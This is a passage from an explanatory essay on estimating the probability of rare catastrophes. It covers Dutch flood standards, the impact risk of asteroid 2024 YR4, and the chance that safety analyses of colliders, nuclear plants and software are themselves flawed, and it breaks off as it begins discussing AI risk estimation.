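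For an efficient standard of 1 in 2,000, Eijgenraam and colleagues gave an 80% range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The largest source of uncertainty was the damage a flood would do. The ranking of the areas was much more stable, as with the eastern American earthquake estimates, so the results support the choice of regions more than the exact standards. But when they calculated the benefits, they assumed that existing dikes met their legal standards. Where the real chance of flooding was 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,250, they understated the present expected loss by a factor of about 12, and the most urgent work might have been to stop seepage rather than to add height.

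### The standards since 2017 and the rising sea

Since 2017 Dutch law has set limits on the probability of flooding itself, so engineers assessing a dike have to account for failure by seepage and sliding. A 1 in 1,250 standard is therefore much harder to meet than it was before.

The new rules also limit each person's chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 per year. The government wanted a minimum level of protection for everyone, whereas Van Dantzig's formula gives a thinly populated area a weak dike because there is little to lose. With a hundredth of the property and the same building costs, the optimum chance of a flood is a hundred times higher. Under the new limit, if a flood would kill 1% of the people in an area, its dikes may have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing per year, even if the economic optimum is higher. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* maps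 the risk with the defences at the time, and it exceeds 1 in 100,000 per year in large parts of the country, mostly because of weaknesses in the ground.

A rising sea has the same effect in the model as a sinking dike. Van Dantzig allowed for dikes to sink by 70 centimetres per century relative to the sea, a figure he called very uncertain. Verhagen's correction for the past 150 years was 22 centimetres per century. That rate roughly doubles the chance of overflow every hundred years, but it does not include the settling of the dikes themselves. Eijgenraam and colleagues found that their recommended standards did not depend on the climate scenario. If the sea rises faster, the main effect is that the dikes must be raised again sooner, so the country can agree on a standard without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

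### A standard that no flood has tested

The calculation was most useful for investment decisions that needed little precision. It showed that dikes far higher than those of 1953 were worth building under almost any assumptions, and the government could use it to compare regions. It did not settle the choice between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 125,000, which depended on reserve strength that nobody had measured. It also did not lead to the most famous works, the dams across the sea inlets of the south-west. Parliament had approved those by 1958, and van Dantzig could only check afterwards that they were economically defensible.

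Seventy years without a flood do not settle who was right about central Holland. The chance of such a record is 99.9% if the true rate is van Dantzig's 1 in 125,000 per year, 99.3% if it is 1 in 10,000, and still 93% if it is 1 in 1,000. A flood would be more informative, because at van Dantzig's rate the chance of one in 70 years is only about 1 in 1,800. But even a flood might not have refuted the old standard's estimate, because 1 in 10,000 was the yearly chance of water reaching the design level, and seepage could have destroyed a dike at a lower level.

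## The chance of an asteroid impact

Astronomers estimate two probabilities of an asteroid impact. The background rate is how often objects of a given size hit the Earth on average, estimated from craters, telescope surveys and explosions in the atmosphere. The impact probability of a known asteroid is the chance that it will hit on a particular date, calculated from measurements of its orbit. Astronomers can usually settle within weeks whether a known asteroid will hit by observing it again, whereas the Dutch may wait centuries for a flood that tests their dike standards.

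### How often asteroids hit the Earth

Written records are far too short to show the rate of large impacts, but the Moon preserves its craters for billions of years. In 1994 the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison published what became the standard estimates of the hazard. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) report in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* that these estimates used impact rates from earlier work based largely on lunar craters. Chapman and Morrison put the chance of a collision with an asteroid or comet about two kilometres wide at 1 in 10,000 per century, and thought it would kill a large fraction of humanity. The Reactor Safety Study had used meteorites as a benchmark for very small risks, but an impact this large was dangerous enough to justify a search for such objects.

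*The Spaceguard Survey*, a 1992 report from a NASA workshop led by Morrison, called for a network of telescopes that would find about 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within 25 years. NASA adopted the 90% goal in 1998 and reached it around 2010.

The search reduced the estimated risk by ruling out impacts from known asteroids. Suppose that the whole 1 in 10,000 chance per century comes from asteroids. Once astronomers have found 90% of them and calculated that none of those will hit in the next hundred years, only the undiscovered 10% could, and the estimate falls to about 1 in 100,000. The real figure is somewhat higher because comets can also hit Earth, and many of them appear only shortly before they arrive.

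As astronomers ruled out impacts by the largest asteroids, smaller ones made up more of the remaining risk. A 2003 NASA study recommended finding 90% of potentially hazardous objects at least 140 metres across. In 2005 Congress made this a legal goal, which NASA has not yet met.

Even smaller objects can do damage. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia with the energy of half a megaton of TNT. It injured more than 1,500 people and damaged over 7,200 buildings, and nobody had detected it beforehand. Peter Brown and colleagues compared it with two decades of airbursts recorded by satellites and other sensors. They needed the longer record because a single explosion is weak evidence of a rate. They concluded that objects tens of metres wide might hit the Earth ten times as often as other methods had suggested. Brown's Western Meteor Group now estimates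 in *Impact Hazard & NEO Flux* that a house-sized rock hits the atmosphere every few decades.

### From an orbit to a probability

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. It is about 60 metres wide, and its orbit would bring it back near Earth on 22 December 2032.

To calculate an impact probability, analysts fit an orbit to the asteroid's measured positions in the sky. Each measurement has a small error, so a range of slightly different orbits fits the data. A computer projects these orbits forward to the date of the encounter. The impact probability is the share of them that hit the Earth, with each orbit weighted by how well it fits the data.

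The simplest example is the possible impact of asteroid 2024 YR4 on the Moon. By spring 2025, astronomers had ruled out an Earth impact in 2032 but not a lunar one. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the asteroid's predicted position along one axis as −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if its true position were between −260,500 and −257,870 km, which is 0.37 to 0.48 standard deviations from the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of impact is 4.2%, which agrees with the official estimate of about 4%.

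The same calculation shows why an impact probability often rises before it falls to zero. The first row below is hypothetical, and the other two use predictions made before and after new observations in February 2026.

| Predicted position | Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| −269,000 km | 46,000 km | 2.2% |
| −269,000 km | 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| −280,610 km | 720 km | Practically zero |

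Halving the uncertainty nearly doubles the probability of impact as long as the target stays well inside the range. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) gave the same explanation when the chance of an Earth impact was rising, saying that the Earth filled more of the region of uncertainty as that region shrank.

Astronomers should not expect an impact probability to rise on average, because if they did, they should already have raised their estimate. Suppose that an asteroid has a 1% chance of impact and new data will rule out half of its possible positions. The probability is then roughly equally likely to double to 2% or fall to zero, so its average stays at 1%. Smaller improvements in the data can produce several rises in a row before one large fall. The first estimates for 2024 YR4 were about 0.05%, so there was at most a 1 in 60 chance that the figure would ever reach 3%.

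### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers introduced the Torino scale in 1999 to tell the public how seriously to take a predicted impact. It combines the probability and energy of the impact in a whole number from 0, for no real risk, to 10, for a certain global catastrophe. At level 3, the chance of an impact is at least 1% and the object could destroy a local area. Adler (2005), in *Impact risk scale revised*, reported that astronomers had changed the wording to avoid needless alarm, after five years of often controversial warnings. Levels 2 to 4, for example, changed from events "meriting concern" to events "meriting attention by astronomers". The change was sensible, because nearly all such warnings end with an all-clear and most require action only from astronomers.

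The Torino scale is too coarse for specialists. Chesley and colleagues pointed out that it gives the same score to an impact in 90 days and one in 90 years, and that two nearly identical cases can get different scores if they are close to a boundary between levels. In the first days after the discovery of 2024 YR4, three centres' estimates agreed to within 20%, but two centres put the asteroid at level 1 and the third put it at level 0.

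Chesley and colleagues proposed the Palermo scale for specialists. It compares the chance of the predicted impact with the chance that some other object of at least the same energy will hit first:

Palermo value = log₁₀[P / (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E^−0.8.

P is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, E is its energy in megatons of TNT, and f is the background rate per year. For 2024 YR4 at its peak on 18 February 2025, the calculation goes as follows:

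1. Analysts had estimated a diameter of about 56 metres. At the scale's standard density of 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre, the asteroid would weigh about 240,000 tonnes. Hitting the Earth at 17 kilometres per second, it would release about 8.2 megatons.
2. The formula gives a background rate of 0.0056 per year for that energy, or one impact in about 180 years.
3. The possible impact was 7.8 years away, so the background chance over that time was about 4.4%.
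4. The peak impact probability was 3.1%. Dividing it by 4.4% gives 0.71, and the logarithm of 0.71 is −0.15.

An impact by 2024 YR4 was therefore about 70% as likely as an impact of at least the same energy by some other object before the same date. *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* says that values between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring and that positive values generally merit some concern.

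The asteroid Apophis had scored much higher in December 2004, when astronomers gave it a chance of about 2.7% of hitting the Earth on 13 April 2029. ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) lists its highest Palermo value as +1.07, or 12 times the background, and its highest Torino level as 4, still the record. Apophis is about 335 metres wide, and the Palermo formula implies that impacts of that energy happen about once in 10,000 years. Astronomers soon ruled out a 2029 impact using images taken earlier in 2004.

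The weak part of the Palermo scale is its background rate. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a presentation by the JPL analyst who led the calculations, gives the average interval between impacts of this size as about 5,000 years, while the Palermo formula gives 180. With the 5,000-year interval, the peak value for 2024 YR4 would have been +1.3, or 20 times the background risk. WordDisk's *Palermo Technical Scale* cites another estimate, that impacts of 10 megatons or more happen once in 1,000 years, with a range of 400 to 1,800. The Palermo formula gives 210 years for impacts of that size.

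The formula works better for other sizes. It gives an explosion as large as Chelyabinsk's about once in 19 years, not far from the satellite record. For one two-kilometre asteroid in Chesley and colleagues' list, it implies a chance of 1 in 9,000 per century, close to Chapman and Morrison's figure. But the formula is a single straight line on a logarithmic graph, so it cannot match the real rates at every size, and 2024 YR4 was in a size range where the disagreement was large enough to change how worrying the asteroid looked.

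### The history of 2024 YR4

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), ESA and NEODyS, an Italian service, each calculated the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a NASA review, describes how the estimates changed. The table adds daily figures for the February drop in the estimates from BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025).

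| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Discovery |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA and ESA discuss the rising estimates |
| 27 January | Just above 1% | Torino level 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations narrow the orbit |
| 20 February | 0.28% | |
| 24 February | 0.004% | International all-clear |

ESA's estimate of the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked at 2.8%, and NEODyS's peaked at 2.3%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports that observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's figure on 19 February.

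All of this uncertainty was epistemic. The asteroid was always going to miss the Earth, and the 3.1% reflected what astronomers knew about its path. With better equipment, they might never have calculated a probability that high. Radar measures an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close, and the large radar telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. Farnocchia told Borzych that by 2 January Arecibo could have achieved the precision that optical telescopes needed months to reach.

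When the asteroid faded from view, it still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. In *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) calculated that such an impact would dig a crater about a kilometre wide and could throw up to 100,000 tonnes of rock into space. They estimated an overall chance of about 1% that the asteroid would hit the Moon at a place from which more than a tenth of this debris would reach the Earth. In that case, satellites could receive years' worth of ordinary meteoroid exposure within days.

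Astronomers had not expected to see the asteroid again until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope detected it in February 2026, when it was far too faint for telescopes on the ground. From these images, De Wit and colleagues calculated that it will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. They also ruled out any impact with the Earth over the next 100 years. ESA announced the lunar result in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

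### Thresholds for warning and planning

Space agencies had agreed on when to act before 2024 YR4 was discovered. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, warns the United Nations and the space agencies when an object wider than 10 metres has an impact probability above 1%. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, where the agencies discuss missions to deflect an asteroid, starts planning when an object wider than 50 metres has an impact probability above 1% and could hit within 50 years.

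IAWN issued its first warning outside an exercise on 29 January 2025. It worked as intended, and the United Nations informed its member states the next day. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the alert on 24 February.

Although 2024 YR4 had met the planning threshold, the advisory group decided on 5 February that it was too early to recommend specific missions. It would reconsider by early May, when the asteroid would have faded. Borzych describes the thresholds as guidance rather than binding rules. Waiting was reasonable because more data were certain to arrive within weeks. Farnocchia's simulations on 4 February had shown that the impact probability would most likely fall below 0.1%, although in the worst case it could exceed 20%. TEPCO had also waited for better evidence at Fukushima, but a tsunami could have struck at any time during its review, whereas 2024 YR4 could not hit Earth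 before 2032.

Waiting could still have been harmful if the probability had stayed high. NASA engineers found that a spacecraft would have had to launch in December 2025 to examine the asteroid well before its next close approach in 2028. They did not think anyone could prepare such a mission in time.

A 1% threshold should produce many false alarms, because 99 out of 100 objects with that probability will miss. Farnocchia pointed out that if objects of this size hit Earth once in 5,000 years and astronomers spot every candidate, there should be a 1% warning about once in 50 years. At the impact rate in the Palermo formula, there would be one about every two years. Only Apophis and 2024 YR4 have reached Torino level 3 or higher since 1999. This is only weak evidence for the lower rate, because most asteroids of this size are still undiscovered.

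The thresholds also apply only to impacts on Earth. The 4% chance of a lunar impact triggered none of them, because neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor the Moon.

### Why these probabilities deserve more trust

An asteroid's path depends almost entirely on gravity, which physicists understand far better than corrosion or human error. After gravity, the largest effect on 2024 YR4 was probably the slight push an asteroid gets from radiating heat unevenly as it rotates. De Wit and colleagues calculated that this push would widen the uncertainty for 2032 by only 5%.

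Astronomers can also test their calculations without waiting for an impact, by comparing each new observation with the asteroid's predicted position. When they found 2024 YR4 with the Webb telescope after eight months, it was half a standard deviation from where they had predicted. Reactor analysts can check the failure rates of pumps and valves in a similar way, but they can rarely observe a whole accident sequence.

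Outsiders can check the work as well. Astronomers publish the observations, and NASA JPL's *Sentry API* (2021) provides JPL's results, including those for objects removed from its risk list. The Asteroid Institute, a private group, did its own impact analysis, which Kennedy (2025) describes in *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk*. Japan's space agency used its own software and got similar but slightly lower figures. By contrast, Lewis and colleagues had found it hard even to trace a calculation through the Reactor Safety Study.

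The record of past warnings is a much weaker test, because the asteroids would probably all have missed even if the probabilities were correct. Besides the three asteroids that have reached level 2 or higher, about 60 have reached level 1, and ESA reports that all of these fell to zero. If Apophis had a 2.7% chance of hitting and 2024 YR4 a 3.1% chance, there was a 94% chance that both would miss, and most of the others had much lower probabilities.

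### Where judgment remains

Analysts have to decide how much to trust each observation. In late January 2025, JPL put the impact probability of 2024 YR4 at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. They had much the same data, but they weighted observations differently, rejected different outliers and treated timing errors differently. About 20% of the reports used an old format with no room for stated errors, and a few observatories had used outdated star catalogues. A biased catalogue can shift many measurements in the same direction, much like a common-cause failure. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) proposes another way of weighting the observations and applies it to 2024 YR4.

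The three centres compared their choices over several days and agreed to accept small differences, but to have their estimates all cross 1% at the same time. This spared the public a confusing dispute over whether a threshold had been reached. It also made their agreement on 27 January weaker independent confirmation, though each centre kept its own method.

Astronomers must also judge whether a faint streak on an old photograph is the right asteroid, because a correct match can greatly improve the calculated orbit and a wrong one can badly distort it. They rejected one supposed sighting from 2018 because 2024 YR4 would have been far too faint for that telescope. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, identified possible images from 2016 and calculated from them that the asteroid would miss the Moon's centre by 22,001 km, with an uncertainty of 49 km. Webb's result differs from theirs by 1.1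 standard deviations, which supports their identification but doesn't prove it.

Impact probabilities for known asteroids leave out the risk from undiscovered ones. If 2024 YR4 had been on a collision course in December 2024, it would have hit two days before anyone found it. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that NASA plans to launch no earlier than September 2027, should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do. Specialists told Borzych that Torino level 1 warnings might then come from several times a year to once a month. De Wit and colleagues warn that many of the new objects will fade before ground-based telescopes can determine their orbits precisely, so some of these warnings could last for years.

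## The chance that a risk analysis is itself wrong

NASA's estimate of 1 in 254 for losing a shuttle largely left out falling foam, and the NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse left out corrosion. Each figure was the chance of disaster assuming the analysis had covered everything important. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that every risk estimate depends on this assumption. It matters most when the estimate is very low, because a mistake in the analysis can then be far more likely than the calculated disaster.

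Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs. Suppose the report's figure is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is. The possible flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure and accounts for 99.9% of it. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubt would hardly have changed the total.

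### Errors in calculations, models and theories

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an analysis into three parts: an adequate background theory (T), a model that applies it adequately to the case (M), and a correct calculation (C). This gives

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on mistakes in risk calculations, so they borrowed error rates from other fields. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill the patient. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Another study estimated that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Based on the hospital figures, Ord and colleagues considered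 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. But most rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion, so these rates don't measure how often a safety argument fails outright.

Their example of a model error is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. They understood the theory, but their model neglected lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The case shows that expert physicists can make a large error even when they know the stakes are high, but not how often they do, since people remember the test because it went wrong.

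Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because of a flaw in his theory, which checking his arithmetic would not have revealed. He calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. This was at least a hundred times too low, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Los Alamos had earlier considered a far worse accident, in which an atomic explosion would start a fusion reaction that spread through the nitrogen in the air. In a laboratory report dated 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction to spread (described in Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). They also admitted that it might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory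 experimental basis.

The report gave no probability, but a famous one comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who in 1959 reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project. By her account, Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and the calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high.

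Compton's figure of three in a million makes little sense as a value of P(X|A), because the fire cannot spread if the physics in the report is right. It is less absurd as a guess at P(X), which includes the chance that the physics was wrong, but there is no sign that Compton meant it that way.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together, and newspapers asked whether it could destroy the Earth. The main worry was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report, including Frank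 Wilczek, who had inadvertently helped to start the alarm.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (by the physicists Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues) relied mainly on theory. A disaster required strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) to last long enough, their charge to be negative, and the collisions to produce them. Experts thought each condition unlikely. Under one deliberately generous model, the chance of making a typical dangerous strangelet in ten years of operation was 2 in 10³⁵.

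They also used the Moon as evidence. Fast heavy nuclei from space, a type of cosmic ray, have been hitting its surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But a strangelet made this way would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest. Depending on what one assumes about the breakup, the Moon's survival means the chance of a disaster at RHIC is at most 1 in 50 billion or at most 1 in 100,000.

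In the first version of the report, the weakest limit was 1 in 10,000, which the physicists wrote left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suggested how they might have reached this conclusion. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible. But if the chance at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one. The chance of none would be e⁻¹, or 37%, so the Moon's survival is little evidence against a risk of that size. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the risk would be 3 in 10,000.

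After Kent's criticism, the physicists removed the reassuring phrases, tightened the calculation by a factor of ten and declined to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version.

A second group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, based their bound on collisions in space. Strangelets made in those collisions would end up in new stars and blow them up, so the observed number of stellar explosions limits the risk. Their main bound was 1 in 50 million over ten years. Kent multiplied it by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths, which he thought no government would accept for a physics experiment. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". He had a point, since a bound is an upper limit and the true risk could be zero. But anyone who says that the bound alone is reassuring has to be willing to run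 the experiment even if the risk is that high.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the second group's argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far above the bound.

Kent also asked what limit would match existing policy. British rules on radioactive waste did not accept a risk above about 1 in a million per year of killing a handful of people. Scaling that limit to the whole population gives about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. It is hard to see how any safety report could demonstrate a risk that low, because if the report had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1 in a trillion.

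### What survival can prove

The Brookhaven report also did not consider that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The Earth's long history would look the same to us whether disasters that destroy planets were extremely rare or we had just been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed this out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, when RHIC had already been running for five years.

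This problem is easy to fix for strangelets and black holes, because astronomers can see that other planets and old stars have survived too. It is harder to fix for vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a more stable state, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural disasters of this kind happen less than about once in a billion years. They took collider disasters to be at least a thousand times rarer than natural ones, which gave an upper limit of 1 in a trillion per year.

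Ord and colleagues presented this as a flaw that had been fixed, but Kent had already objected to the fix in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive long enough to produce observers, so we can't infer the rate from when the Earth formed. The argument works only for disasters that also destroy a region before its planets form. Vacuum decay, the case where Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument, seems to be such a disaster, so the objection matters less there. Kent's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that on the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions, collider disasters were only ten times rarer than natural ones. That would weaken the limit to 1 in 10 billion.

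### Black holes at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, faced similar fears about black holes before it started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind Hawking radiation questioned it.

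Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. CERN's official review, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, used their results. Cosmic rays have already made about 100,000 times as many collisions on Earth, at the LHC's energy or above, as the LHC was due to make. But black holes made by cosmic rays would move fast and might pass straight through the planet, while a few of the LHC's might be slow enough to stay. The two papers answer this with three lines of argument:

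| Argument | Weak point |
|---|---|
| Microscopic black holes decay almost at once | No experiment has detected Hawking radiation |
| If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which still exist | Black holes might lose their charge even if they do not decay |
| Stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see | The calculation needs models of extra dimensions, cosmic rays and stars |

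The third argument has some room for error. It depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would strengthen gravity. If that distance is under about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to do harm. If it is over about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs (dense dead stars) would not have survived as long as they have. The ranges overlap, so even with a moderate mistake in either limit, every distance would still fall in at least one of them.

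Later work found imperfections. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, studied a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They found that Giddings and Mangano had assumed the lowest possible mass for all black holes when calculating how many the Earth would trap. For the larger machine, this assumption would miss roughly a third to a half of them. The mistake did not threaten the LHC's safety case, which does not depend on how many black holes the Earth traps. Sokolov and Pshirkov also thought black holes might lose their charge even without Hawking radiation, which weakens the second argument. For the proposed machine, they could rule out stable charged black holes but not all neutral ones.

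Four of the five people who wrote the official review worked at CERN. One of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", according to Johnson. CERN avoided stating probabilities, and its chief scientist said officials had instructions to call the risk zero.

Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster at the LHC would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, which is generous, and 6.5 billion people are alive, the chance of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low and concluded that the report should not be the final word on the LHC's safety. The LHC's years of operation since then do not settle the dispute, because a disaster was very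 unlikely even by the critics' numbers.

### How far the argument goes

The weakest part of the formula is P(X|not A), for which there are almost never any data. The example at the start used 1 in 1,000, but other values are just as easy to write down:

| Chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

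A flaw in an argument for safety only returns the reader to what she would have believed without the argument, and is not itself evidence of danger. For example, Jaffe and colleagues argued that the unlikely assumptions that defeat the evidence from the Moon do not make dangerous strangelets any easier to produce. A flaw can also be harmless. Kent had doubled a figure in his paper by mistake, and when he corrected it in 2015, after Johnson queried it, his conclusions stood. P(not A) should therefore count only errors serious enough to remove the reason for confidence, and these must be rarer than errors in general.

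Another objection is that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described a specific way it could cause a disaster. The reply is sound for pencils but less clear-cut for colliders because, as Kent acknowledged, new physics might also lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and nobody can estimate that chance either.

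The paper also applies its argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that its argument is wrong and safety reports should be taken at face value, the report's estimate of 1 in a billion still rises to about 1 in 10 million.

Adding arguments can reduce the risk from a flaw, but only if the arguments fail independently. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If their flaws are unrelated, both fail in 1 in a million cases. If the chance of disaster when both fail is 1 in 1,000, the remaining risk is 1 in a billion. If instead a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, as in the example of the two diesel generators, both fail in about 1 in 10,000 cases and the remaining risk is a hundred times higher.

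Kent warned that the theoretical and Moon-based arguments for RHIC's safety were not independent, because the Moon-based argument also relies on theory about how strangelets form and move. CERN's three lines of argument share less physics, although Giddings and Mangano developed all three in one paper. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a "red team" to argue that the danger is real.

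### Limits on what a plant owner may claim

A regulator can avoid estimating P(not A) by refusing to accept very low numbers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear plants, does this for common-cause failures. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), an owner whose safety system relies on duplicate or diverse parts should generally not claim that a common cause will disable it less often than once in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the lowest figure that data and methods can support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. An owner with exceptionally good data can argue for a lower figure.

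The limit would have raised several estimates made with 1970s methods. Three diesel generators that each fail once in 350 attempts would all fail together about once in 43 million attempts if they were independent, but under the limit the owner could claim no better than 1 in 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in a billion for three control rods is one ten-thousandth of the limit.

An owner who needs to reduce risk should provide at least two independent safety measures, using different equipment in separate places. This is better than a more optimistic calculation because it changes the plant itself. But someone still has to judge whether the measures are independent, which is the same completeness problem that troubled the Lewis panel in 1978.

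### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Software makes the problem worse because it fails in situations that its designers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out like a pump, and every copy has the same fault. In 1993, Butler and Finelli in the United States and Littlewood and Strigini in Britain showed that testing cannot establish the reliability wanted from the most critical programs, such as aircraft flight controls. The usual target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing on a thousand computers in parallel would still take about 340 years.

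Littlewood and Strigini also put the point in Bayesian terms. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees *t* hours without a failure, should give the program this chance of surviving another *s* hours:

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s).

If an engineer has no reason for confidence in a system before testing it, then after a year of perfect operation the chance of another perfect year is only 50%. After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving a billion more hours is 1 in 100,000. Any greater confidence must rest on good reasons she had before the test began, and those reasons can be wrong too.

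Writing several versions of the program and taking the majority output does not remove the limit, because separate programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli also pointed out that showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as the original claim.

ONR accepts that computer-based safety systems are too complex for traditional reliability methods, and asks owners to justify them with several separate lines of evidence. It also limits the reliability that owners can claim, which makes testing practical. Engineers can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands by running about 30,000 trials without a failure, provided that the trials resemble the emergencies the system will face.

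## Applying these methods to AI

Developers of the most advanced AI systems usually decide which safeguards a model needs by testing what it can do. If a model helps too much with cyberattacks, for example, the developer adds protections. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and against whom. Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate the risk itself with methods borrowed from nuclear engineering.

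### Which conditions hold for AI

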